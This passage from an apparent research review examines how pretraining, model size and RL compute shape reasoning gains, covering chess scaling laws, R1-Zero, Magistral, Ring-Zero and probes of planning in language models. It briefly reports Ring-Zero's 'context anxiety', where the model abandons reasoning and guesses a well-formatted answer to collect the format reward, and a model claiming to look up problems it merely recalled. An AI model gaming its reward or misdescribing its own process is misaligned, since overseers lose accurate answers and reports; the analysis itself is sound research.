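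The main comparison used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each taken from several points in pretraining, making 36 combinations. RL ran for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. The test had 1,480 puzzles in five bands of difficulty.

### A law connecting pretraining to RL

Shen and colleagues found that a fairly simple formula describes accuracy after RL:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

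| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| R | pass@1 after RL, on puzzles in the third and fourth difficulty bands |
| L | pretraining loss, or how badly the pretrained model predicts moves in unseen human games |
| N | number of parameters |
| T | number of pretraining tokens |
| C_RL | compute spent on RL, counted in arithmetic operations |
| C_ref | a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ operations |

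When a model has had exactly the reference amount of RL, the second term is zero and f(L) alone gives its accuracy. The fitted version is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 · e^(−12.85 L)

This curve predicts 14% accuracy after RL at a pretraining loss of 0.55 and 24% at a loss of 0.50, so a modest improvement in pretraining makes a large difference.

The function g is the slope, or how much accuracy rises each time RL compute increases tenfold. It has the form

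g(N, T) = a + b · log₁₀ T + c · log₁₀ N

To test the formula, Shen and colleagues refitted it with one model size left out at a time. The value of b stayed between 0.016 and 0.019, which means that with ten times as many pretraining tokens, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves accuracy by about 1.7 percentage points more. The value of c ranged from 0.004 to 0.014, so with a model ten times larger, the same increase in RL compute improves accuracy by 0.4 to 1.4 points more.

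The rank correlation between lower pretraining loss and higher accuracy was 0.93 at low RL compute and rose to 0.99 at the reference amount. The correlation between the slope and the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84. Pretraining loss predicted accuracy after extensive RL more closely than accuracy before RL, so differences in pretraining that hardly showed in a model's early scores became clearer as RL went on.

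In this law, size matters mostly because larger models reach a lower loss. A smaller model that reaches the same loss with more data should have about the same accuracy at the reference amount of RL. This is good evidence that we can't assume results from a poorly pretrained model hold for a better pretrained one. But the experiment varied the amount of pretraining data, not its breadth, since all the data were human chess games.

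The formula also suggests how to divide a compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL gave limited gains when it started from a weak pretrained model, so at low budgets most of the compute was best used for pretraining. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew.

### How far the chess law reaches

The law is less reliable for models larger than those used to fit it. When Shen and colleagues left out all runs at one model size and predicted them from the rest, the typical error was 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points for models with 20, 50 or 200 million parameters, but 4.8 points for those with 680 million. The 680-million-parameter models were only 3.4 times larger than the largest models left in the fit, while today's large language models are more than a thousand times larger still.

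A mistake in the supervised stage may also have exaggerated the effect of size. Shen and colleagues meant to adjust the models to handle longer sequences than in pretraining, but the adjustment did not take effect. A later comparison showed that it helps smaller models most, so the smaller ones probably started RL at a disadvantage.

To test whether the pattern holds outside chess, Shen and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly of mathematical text. They gave 14 checkpoints, from 10 billion tokens onward, the same supervised training and up to 3,000 steps of GRPO. Checkpoints with lower loss again reached higher accuracy after RL, and those with more pretraining improved faster. This supports the claim that more pretraining makes RL more productive. The experiment doesn't test the effect of model size, because all the checkpoints were the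 same size, and it measured only pass@1.

### What RL changed in the chess models

RL raised pass@1 at every model size. Pass@16 rose sharply at the start of RL and then more slowly in the 20-million-parameter model, but in the larger models it stayed nearly flat and in some cases fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining could raise pass@16 more than RL did.

Within this range of sizes, RL increased the number of puzzles solved within 16 attempts mainly in the smallest model. One would expect the opposite if discovery became easier with scale. But 16 attempts are few, so RL could have made many very rare solutions somewhat more likely without changing pass@16 much.

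To understand the flat average, Shen and colleagues examined individual positions. They estimated the probability that a 50-million-parameter model would play each legal move by averaging over 128 samples of its reasoning. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three.

On hard puzzles, two opposite changes became more common. In some positions, RL lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three. In others, the correct move stayed outside the top three while RL made the most probable wrong move even more likely. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. Supervised training spread the probability over many moves. RL then raised the right move to first place, although another wrong move kept substantial probability.

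Strict sharpening, which raises the model's earlier probabilities to a power, describes RL's changes poorly. The best single power explained only 17% of the change, while using a separate power for each position typically explained 49%. Many of the correct moves that RL raised into the top three would still count as sharpening in a coverage test.

Since the reasoning consists of moves, Shen and colleagues could also reconstruct each model's search. During RL, both the 20- and 50-million-parameter models searched more alternatives at each point but no further ahead. The moves they searched got better and more often included the right one, and the models more often chose the best move they had searched. Still, after 1,000 steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's searches contained the correct line to a depth of four moves.

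RL on these models therefore improved their choice of candidate moves more than their ability to look ahead. The supervised examples may be partly responsible, because their continuations averaged only about five moves, counting both players. A model trained on few deep searches will rarely produce one for RL to reward. Larger models might search deeper with the same examples, or they might need examples with longer continuations.

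### How far RL curves can be extrapolated

The chess law treats accuracy as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of RL compute. That can only hold for a while, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is accuracy before RL, and A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches as compute increases without limit. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

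Khatri and colleagues tested the curve in one of the largest published experiments on RL training, which used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, which has about 109 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continued to 45,000. Accuracy followed the predicted curve closely in both cases.

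These forecasts were about a model already in training, not a larger one. Each curve applies to a single model and dataset, and Khatri and colleagues say the next step is to find laws that include model size and pretraining compute. Scout had a much higher estimated ceiling and passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, but the two models differed in design as well as size.

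The chess study offers some cleaner evidence that pretraining affects the ceiling. Shen and colleagues could estimate the ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter model, because RL didn't run long enough at other sizes. Across ten runs with that model, the ceiling ranged from 12% to 47% and was generally higher in runs that started with a lower pretraining loss. Since all ten models were the same size, better pretraining alone seems to have raised the ceiling.

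Calling A a "ceiling" can mislead, because it also depends on how developers run the training. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised A from 52% to 61% by using more precise arithmetic in the network's final layer. Longer answers and larger batches also raised it. A curve that levels off therefore shows the limit of a model with a particular training recipe and dataset, and a better recipe may exceed that limit. The curve describes average accuracy, so it does not show a limit on coverage.

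### Smooth trends and new behaviour

It can be hard to tell which curve a run is following, even when extrapolating only a short way. Cheng and colleagues fitted a straight line and an S-shaped curve to the first 200 steps of their two runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, and the fits were often almost equally good. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included coding problems levelled off on several tests, as the S-shaped curve predicted, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its performance.

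Forecasts were also less reliable for problems unlike those used in training. Predictions held up well for mathematics and for the average across tests, but less well for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They also noticed that with small batches, accuracy on these held-out problems kept rising after performance on separate tests had stalled. An accurate forecast for problems similar to the training set can therefore overstate how much the model will improve on other problems.

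Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of why the curves are so regular. In a simplified mathematical model where RL only shifts the choice among existing strategies, they prove that accuracy approximately follows both kinds of curve over a limited range. One would therefore expect steady, predictable improvement if RL created no new strategies. Such improvement doesn't rule out new strategies, though, because the average of many separate breakthroughs on different problems could also look smooth.

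A single breakthrough is much harder to forecast. In the second stage of the Manufactoria experiment, a curve fitted to the first 400 steps would have given almost no warning of the sudden jump in success. Fitting a curve to accuracy requires some correct answers, which are missing before a model first learns to solve a kind of problem.

Partial measures can sometimes show that an ability is developing before it changes the model's choices. In the chess models, researchers could track how deep the search goes, or how much probability the model gives the correct move before it starts to choose it. Repeating these measurements across model sizes would show whether deeper search develops gradually as pretraining improves. Shen and colleagues report the search measurements for models with 20 and 50 million parameters, which is too narrow a range to show whether a much larger model would search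 deeper.

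## Published training runs on very large models

Few researchers can afford to repeat a trillion-parameter training run at several sizes, so most evidence about very large models comes from developers' reports on their own runs. These developers mainly want a strong model, and they usually report single-attempt accuracy rather than coverage. Three runs are especially relevant: DeepSeek's R1-Zero, Mistral's Magistral Medium, and Ring-Zero, which used the same method on models with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters.

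### R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. After RL, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports a score of 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems, when the model answers each problem several times and only its most common answer counts.

Supervised training added little to R1-Zero's result. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model, using worked examples and several further stages of training, and R1 scored 79.8%. R1-Zero is better for studying RL because its gains can't come from worked examples added after pretraining.

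R1-Zero's training data also differed greatly from the data in the small-model studies. Its 10,400 training steps amounted to 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 questions with an average of 26 rollouts each. In the Omni-MATH experiment by Yue and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 questions with about 230 rollouts each. R1-Zero trained on about a hundred times as many questions, with about a ninth as many rollouts for each. This left much less opportunity for the overtraining that reduced coverage in some small models.

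A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 26 attempts. But if a tenth of the problems were that hard, the model would still solve about 500 of them, so a large set of problems can help a model find rare solutions even when it gets few attempts at each problem.

At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's training, DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The model could now finish solutions that the old limit would have cut off, so the jump in accuracy isn't evidence that a new ability emerged at that point.

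DeepSeek also describes an "aha moment" in which an intermediate version of the model stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, wrote that it had noticed something, and started checking its work from the beginning. The word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections around this stage of training.

However, much smaller base models sometimes do this without any RL. Yue and colleagues give an example in which the Qwen2.5-7B base model had to calculate how many residents of a town owned each of four items. It got a negative number, rejected it as impossible, and tried again. The second attempt also led to a contradiction, and the third gave the correct answer, 73.

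The third attempt still had two errors, which cancelled out. The model added 195, 367, 562 and 900 and got 1,924 instead of 2,024, then used 805 where it should have had 905. So a model can write words of self-correction, such as "wait", without checking its work well, and counting those words doesn't show whether RL improved the checking. A better measure would be how often rechecking corrects a wrong result.

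The obvious test of discovery is to sample DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero many times on the same problems. On their project page, Yue and colleagues said that they were working on this comparison and that a larger model or more training data might change their result. Making 1,024 attempts at each of the 30 AIME problems takes 30,720 answers per model, or up to a billion tokens at R1-Zero's original length limit. This is expensive, but a large developer could easily afford it, since 30,720 answers is less than 1% of the number of rollouts in R1-Zero's training.

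### A coverage test on Magistral Medium

Yue and colleagues did test one model close to the frontier of its time, Magistral Medium. The French developer Mistral released it in June 2025 with a second reasoning model, Magistral Small. According to Axios' *Mistral debuts its first reasoning models* (2025), Small has 24 billion parameters and an open licence, while Medium is more powerful and proprietary. Mistral trained Medium with RL alone, starting from Mistral Medium 3 and using no answers from other reasoning models. Mistral's model card *Magistral Small 2506* lists Medium's accuracy as 73.6% on AIME 2024 and 65% on AIME 2025.

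In a 2025 NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary comparison of Magistral Medium with its starting model. RL brought large gains when the models had few attempts but little or no improvement when they had many. The researchers concluded that their finding "currently holds" for highly capable reasoning models.

This makes it harder to dismiss the original result as a peculiarity of weak models. It is weaker evidence about size, because Mistral has not disclosed Medium's parameter count. The starting model was also a finished product rather than a base model, so earlier training had already shaped its answers.

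A tie at large k doesn't prove that the trained model learned nothing new either. The trained model may have gained some solutions and lost others, as happened in the overtraining study by Chen and colleagues, or both models may have solved nearly everything on the test.

In the same talk, Yue and colleagues listed larger models and more varied RL data as possible ways to overcome the limit. They suggested that larger models generalise reasoning patterns better, and that varied data could form a natural curriculum in which a model learns skills and then combines them.

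### Ring-Zero at two sizes

Ring-Zero, published in July 2026, is the most direct study of zero RL at very large scale. It starts from two base models in the Ling-2.5 family. The larger has 1 trillion parameters and uses 63 billion for each token. The smaller has 104 billion and uses 7.4 billion, so its computation per token is close to that of the 7-billion-parameter models in many earlier studies.

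The full training procedure had four stages:

1. The base model had zero RL, with 16 rollouts per question. The maximum response length started at about 4,000 tokens and doubled every 800 steps until it reached about 64,000. After 2,800 steps, the developers switched the larger model to harder problems.
2. They selected good answers from the resulting model, cut out repetition and circular reasoning, and trained the original base model on them. They call this self-distillation.
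3. A second round of RL gave each answer equal weight regardless of length. In the first round, longer answers had counted for more, which encouraged the model to keep writing.
4. A third round taught the model to use short, medium or long reasoning, depending on an instruction in the prompt.

A correct answer earned one point, and following the required format earned another. The format required separate tags for the reasoning and the answer, and the model had to stop after closing the last tag. At first a program checked the answers. For harder problems, whose answers can take many equivalent forms, another language model compared the model's answer with a reference answer.

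The table shows single-attempt accuracy on three years of AIME and on the February 2026 round of HMMT, another American mathematics competition.

| Model and training | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2026 (%) | HMMT 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion, first round of RL | 71.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104 billion, trained on the larger model's answers | 86.2 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
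| 1 trillion, first round of RL | 89.1 | 83.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1 trillion, self-distillation | 92.3 | 87.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion, second round of RL | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 78.1 |

The larger model reached its first-round scores in 3,600 steps, while the smaller one was still 16 to 20 points behind on these tests after 5,200. Memorised problems probably don't explain the difference, since it was about as large on AIME 2026 as on AIME 2024.

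The developers conclude that the larger model learns faster and has a higher ceiling. It did learn faster per step, but each step took far more compute. The larger model uses 8.5 times as many parameters per token, so if the two models' answers were equally long, its 3,600 steps took about six times as much compute as the smaller model's 5,200. The evidence for a higher ceiling is weaker, because both models were improving steadily, according to the developers.

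They also report that the gap widens on harder tests, but their figures don't consistently show this. The gap was 17 points on AIME 2024 and about 21 on the February 2025 round of HMMT, but only 16 on the 2026 round, where both models scored lower than on any of the other five tests they both took.

A more basic problem is that the main results don't include the two base models. The larger model may have been far ahead before RL, in which case the final gap would overstate how much more it gained from RL. The developers also don't separate the effect of size from the effect of any differences in pretraining.

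*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also supports the claim that larger models learn faster. It reports that, among Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones used both data and compute more efficiently in RL, but that the improvement in learning efficiency tended to level off as models grew. If that continues above 72 billion parameters, each further increase in size would speed up learning by less.

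### Did coverage grow?

The Ring-Zero developers also measured pass@1024 during early training. It rose at first and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a discovery phase, in which RL brings out reasoning patterns the model had not previously shown, followed by a sharpening phase, in which RL makes the model use those patterns more reliably.

This is more direct evidence of growing coverage than R1-Zero or Magistral Medium provides. But neither the text nor the figure caption identifies the model or the test. The developers also don't report a matching curve for a second model size, so the result can't show that coverage grows more at 1 trillion parameters than at 104 billion, or that a much smaller model trained the same way would behave differently.

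The early rise may partly come from learning the answer format. A base model could solve a problem but fail the automatic check because it omits a closing tag or continues writing after its answer. This often happened in the Countdown experiments by Zhou and Li. Ring-Zero's developers could test this explanation by rescoring the base model's answers with a checker that accepts any clearly stated final answer.

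Longer responses can also raise pass@1024, because one long response may contain several attempts. There is some evidence that this doesn't fully explain the accuracy of Ring-Zero's final version. In its short mode, it scored 82.3% on AIME 2024 with responses averaging about 2,400 tokens, which leaves little room for repeated attempts.

But on AIME 2025, the short mode scored 64.0% and the long mode 91.0%, so extended reasoning helped much more there. The short mode's unusually good score on AIME 2024 may also mean that the model had memorized some of those older problems. These scores don't show how much of the benefit of longer reasoning comes from trying again.

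The levelling off is also ambiguous. If the developers used one year of AIME, the test had only 30 problems, and the model may have had almost none left to solve.

How much of the rise counts as discovery also depends on the starting model's success rate. AceReason-Nemotron, a smaller NVIDIA model trained with RL after distillation, solved four AIME 2024 problems that its 7-billion-parameter starting model had missed in 64 attempts. When Yue and colleagues sampled the starting model more often, it solved three within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. Ring-Zero's 1,024 attempts are a much stricter test than 64, but the starting model might still have solved some of the problems Ring-Zero appeared to discover if given a few thousand more.

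The developers' explanation is close to the sharpening view. They describe the new reasoning patterns as dormant after pretraining, and call the pretrained model's knowledge "a rigid upper bound" for RL. In their view, RL can't produce a mathematical concept or proof technique that was missing from the pretraining data.

These statements are compatible with a rise in pass@1024, because RL can take a solution the base model could already produce, but only very rarely, and make it common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

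The curve also doesn't contradict the drops in coverage seen in small models, because the Ring-Zero developers tracked pass@1024 only during early training. Coverage might have fallen later, as it did in the 7-billion-parameter Omni-MATH run.

### Behaviours that appeared at 1 trillion parameters

The developers report that the larger model began to organise its work into steps, check its results and compare different approaches without being rewarded for doing so. With the 104-billion-parameter model, they had needed a hand-designed reward to encourage structured formatting and self-verification. They see this as a case of scale making human-designed aids unnecessary.

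If the contrast is real, it is a case of emergence. But the developers illustrate the behaviours with excerpts and don't count them. To show emergence, they would need to measure how often the behaviours occur in both base models and both trained models. A small difference in how often the base models check their answers could be enough to produce the contrast, since RL can reinforce the habit only when it appears in a rollout.

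The example of self-verification is fairly convincing. The model had to find the volume of liquid in a partly filled cylindrical tank. It compared the results of a standard formula and an integral, and both gave the correct answer. It also wrote that it was looking up similar problems, though it was presumably recalling them.

In the example of parallel reasoning, the model used a second method to solve a probability problem about a bride who steps towards or away from a church depending on the colour of a rose. It got 10/11, which is correct if she enters by taking a single step past the entrance. But it had written at the start that she must receive all ten red roses to enter, and it evidently didn't use the comparison to identify the conflict between its two readings of the problem.

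Another behaviour, which the developers call "context anxiety", looks more like a side effect of the reward. When the model seems to be running out of room, it stops reasoning and guesses. In their example, it was counting the triangles in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal when it gave up and answered 20, citing a similar problem it said it had found. The correct answer is 110, because any two of the 11 grid points on the diagonal define one triangle on each side. RL directly encourages this guessing, because a well-formatted guess earns the format point and might also be right, while an unfinished response earns nothing.

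The model also used slang, such as "brain fart" for a mistake, which the developers attribute to internet discussions in the pretraining data. Self-checking could have a similar origin, since people also correct themselves there, and the Qwen2.5-7B example shows that a much smaller base model can do it. RL may have made an existing behavior more common and more effective in the larger model. Whether the numbered steps show that the model planned its solution in advance is a separate question.

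### What held the smaller model back

The second row of the table may help explain why the 104-billion-parameter model did worse. When the developers trained its base version on the larger model's answers, it scored 86.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 71.7% after its own RL. It also scored 12 to 15 points higher on the other tests.

The network was therefore large enough to reason much better than it did after its own RL. This suggests that exploration was a major obstacle. Training on the larger model's answers gave the smaller model solutions that it would rarely or never have found on its own, along with the methods behind them.

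Choosing and tidying good answers removes a lot of noise, but that alone probably doesn't explain the smaller model's improvement. When the larger model's base version trained on selected answers from its own RL run, it gained only 3 to 5 points over that run. A direct control would train the smaller base model on selected answers from its own RL run.

Model size still mattered. After each model's own RL, the smaller model was 17 points behind the larger one on AIME 2024 and 19 points behind on AIME 2026. After the smaller model was trained on the larger one's answers, those gaps were 6 and 10 points, and on most of the tests the gap roughly halved. As a rough estimate, half of the larger model's advantage came from finding better solutions during RL, and half from differences in capacity, knowledge or pretraining that the answers couldn't make up for.

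Smaller models can learn much of this reasoning from examples. DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from R1 to train a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. The Ring-Zero developers used 100,000 of their model's answers to train a Qwen2.5 model of the same size, which scored 78.4%, about the same as R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters.

This is a reason to be careful when interpreting a failed RL run on a small model. The model may have been unable to find good solutions but able to use them if someone had supplied them. A larger model might find such solutions itself, and its developers could then train smaller models on them. But the distilled models' scores are for single attempts, so they don't show how much the models' coverage grew. The answers they were trained on may also have taught them new mathematical knowledge, as well as better ways to use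 what they already knew.

### Differences in the training recipe

Besides model size, these runs differ from the small-model studies in how quickly training can make a rare choice more common. Under GRPO's clipping rule, with a typical limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 1%, for example, gets no further push in that update once it reaches 1.2%. This makes the model slower to learn unusual first steps that lead to good solutions.

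Ring-Zero's algorithm limits the size of each token's update but never reduces it to zero. In tests on the 104-billion-parameter model, two algorithms that favour rare tokens in a similar way reduced the share of groups with no correct rollout much faster than ordinary GRPO did. DeepSeek also set a very loose limit in the first RL stage of R1, letting a token's probability rise elevenfold before clipping applied. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that a tight limit discards the learning signal from many tokens and makes the model worse.

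Pushing rare tokens harder makes training less stable. One program generates the rollouts and another updates the model, and rounding differences give them slightly different probabilities for the same token. In the Ring-Zero tests, these differences grew until an uncorrected run collapsed within about 800 steps. The developers kept training stable by correcting for the mismatch and penalising the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself. They also used more precise arithmetic in the most sensitive parts of the network, including the final layer, where Khatri and colleagues had found that extra precision raises the estimated ceiling.

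The choice of problems differed too. The Ring-Zero developers found that the model could solve 67.6% of ordinary mathematics problems within about 4,000 tokens, and that training on too many easy problems stalled learning. They recommend making the problems harder as the model improves. This agrees with the overtraining study, where repeated updates on problems the model could already solve caused much of the loss of coverage.

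All of these methods could be used on a 7-billion-parameter model, but most of the small-model studies did not use them. Some of the apparent effect of scale may therefore come from better training. The best available check on this is the 104-billion-parameter Ring-Zero model. Its first round of RL used the same configuration as the larger model's, but it still learned much more slowly. Running the same recipe on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and measuring pass@1024 before and after, would show how much of the difference remains at the sizes most researchers have studied.

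## Evidence that planning appears with scale

Planning means choosing a later step or goal before producing the steps that lead to it. A model can write a numbered list of steps without planning them, so neat structure alone doesn't support the Ring-Zero developers' claim of "localized forward planning". A model might plan in its written reasoning, where anyone can read the plan, or only in its internal activity.

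Written plans are easy to find in a model's output, but they may not affect its answer. To show that a plan matters, researchers have to check that the model follows it and that changing the plan changes the answer.

Internal planning is harder to detect. One approach is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a later word from the network's activity at an earlier point. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) argues that a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict the numbers far ahead, even though the model needs no plan to continue the series.

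They therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word has two causal effects. It must make the model produce that word (forward planning), and it must shape the words in between so that they lead up to that word (backward planning). Researchers can test both by altering the representation and seeing what the model writes.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Researchers at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, on Claude 3.5 Haiku. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the test. Asked to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

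When the researchers traced why the model ended the second line with "rabbit", they found that internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of that line. This suggests that the model considered possible rhymes in advance instead of looking for one only when it reached the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the sentence changed along with its last word. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time.

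This experiment meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also studied only one closed model and didn't compare it with smaller versions or with the same model before RL, so the experiment can't show where the ability came from.

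Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a newer tool that translates a model's activity into ordinary text. The tool's output shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end a couplet with "rabbit". This suggests that planning isn't peculiar to one model, although reading a plan is weaker evidence than changing it and observing the effect on the model's output.

### One model family at several sizes

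Hanna and Ameisen studied five instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to see how planning changes with size. They began with sentences in which a short word depends on the word after it. For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" must first write "an".

| Task | What the model must prepare for | Result |
|---|---|---|
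| English articles | "an" before a word such as "accountant" | The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it; the two smallest always wrote "a" |
| English verbs | "is" before "1" in a subtraction problem | Perfect from 8 billion parameters; smaller models mostly wrote "are" |
| Spanish articles | "la" before a feminine noun | No model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it |
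| Couplets | A line that leads naturally to its rhyme | The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, with little sign of backward planning |

The small models subtracted correctly but failed the verb task. They produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb.

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the upcoming word while the model was choosing the article. When they switched these features off, the models became less likely to write "an" in cases they had got right. When they made the features five times stronger in cases the models had got wrong, "an" became much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Strengthening random features didn't help. The mid-sized models therefore had part of the mechanism, but often failed to activate it.

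Hanna and Ameisen found similar mechanisms for "an accountant" and "is 1 dog left". The first might not count as planning, since a model could treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left". Even so, these are plans for the very next word.

The couplets required the models to plan further ahead, and most of the evidence suggests that they did not. The Qwen3 models typically began the second line with little planning, detected that the line was about to end, and then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so there was some planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

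Hanna and Ameisen found hints of planning over a few words. Some features for "night" became active early enough to help produce "in the night". When they strengthened the features for a target word in simple stories, larger models more often adapted the words before it to fit. Even with the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the target word, made sense and had been adapted in this way.

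A test of only ten sentences in Chinese, where the choice of a counting word depends on the noun that follows, showed a similar trend. Swapping the features that represent the planned noun produced the expected counting word in about 20% of cases in the weakest model and 52% in the strongest.

### Does planning need a large model?

By contrast, Maar and colleagues found signs of planning in all 23 open models they tested, which came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had 1 to 32 billion parameters. The signs were stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones.

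They used a simpler method. They averaged the model's activity over many lines with one ending, such as "-ing", did the same for another, such as "-ight", and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. In most cases, the model's second line switched to the new rhyme about as often as the model could rhyme at all.

To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of the second line and asked each model to fill the gap without seeing the first line, so the model had no reason to rhyme. Every model still chose a word with the intended sound more often than chance, so the rest of the line must have made words with that sound more likely.

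One weakness of this test is that a rhyming word may also suit the subject. If a first line ending in "night" is about darkness, the second line is likely to end in "light" whether or not the model planned it. But Maar and colleagues also found a planning effect in answers to questions. When they shifted a model from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

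The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues looked for any measurable effect, while Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether a model reliably chose the right word. A 1-billion-parameter model might give "an" a higher probability when it is correct and still write "a" nearly every time. In the couplet tests, Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they tested whether the line helped, so they could have missed a weak contribution from the line. Planning may therefore grow gradually with model size and only appear to emerge suddenly when a test requires reliable success.

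Researchers can better test whether a model has prepared a rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did, by changing its activity there than by changing its representation of the first line's last word. Changing that representation changes the word the model has to rhyme with, which is a lot like editing the prompt.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two places in 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The study used five pairs of first lines, such as one ending in "fright" and another in "fear". While the model wrote a second line to follow one of them, the study replaced its activity at the chosen token with its activity from the other first line. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the last word of that other line.

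| Model | Activity replaced at last word (%) | Activity replaced at line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3, 12 billion | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3, 8 billion | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | 75 | 2 |

Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model relied on the line break, while every other model continued to rely on the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui traced most of the line break's effect to five attention heads, small components that copy information from one position in the text to another.

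The probe results were very different. In all three families, probes predicted the coming rhyme from the line break more accurately in larger models. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model contained this information but didn't use it.

There is reason to discount evidence of planning that comes from probes alone. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) reports that probes found stronger signs of planning in larger models within four families, with sizes from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of its experiments, in which a probe predicts which animal the model will introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probe worked fairly well on some models. But when they replaced the activity at the end of the prompt with activity from a story that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. The model could have stored the plan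 elsewhere in the prompt, but the probe had not found something the model relied on.

### Written strategy during RL

Reasoning models can write thousands of words before they answer, so they can also plan in that text. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) argues that RL improves this reasoning in two overlapping phases. The model first becomes reliable at routine work such as arithmetic and formatting. After that, most of the improvement comes from better strategy.

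The study covered eight language and vision-language models, including Qwen and Llama models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. To separate strategy from routine execution, the researchers collected phrases of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They counted a group as strategic if it appeared in many different solutions, and counted everything else as execution. Typical strategic phrases are "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that".

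Early in training, the models often became much more certain about the execution tokens. The variety of strategic phrases then rose, along with accuracy and answer length. Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to classify mistakes in failed answers, and planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors.

As with the word "wait" in R1-Zero's answers, more varied strategic phrases don't necessarily mean better planning. Longer answers have room for more kinds of phrases. And if planning errors were the most common errors to begin with, their number could fall the most even if RL reduced every kind of error by the same proportion.

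A change to the training method provides a more direct test. Wang and colleagues modified GRPO so that strategic phrases had a different advantage from the rest of the answer:

A_new = A + 0.2 × |A|

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct. The version of GRPO used here subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The new rule changes these to 0.9 and −0.2 for strategic phrases. If a phrase appeared equally often in all 16 answers, its positive and negative advantages would cancel out under ordinary GRPO, but the new rule would make the phrase more likely. The method therefore encourages strategic language in general, as well as the phrases that helped.

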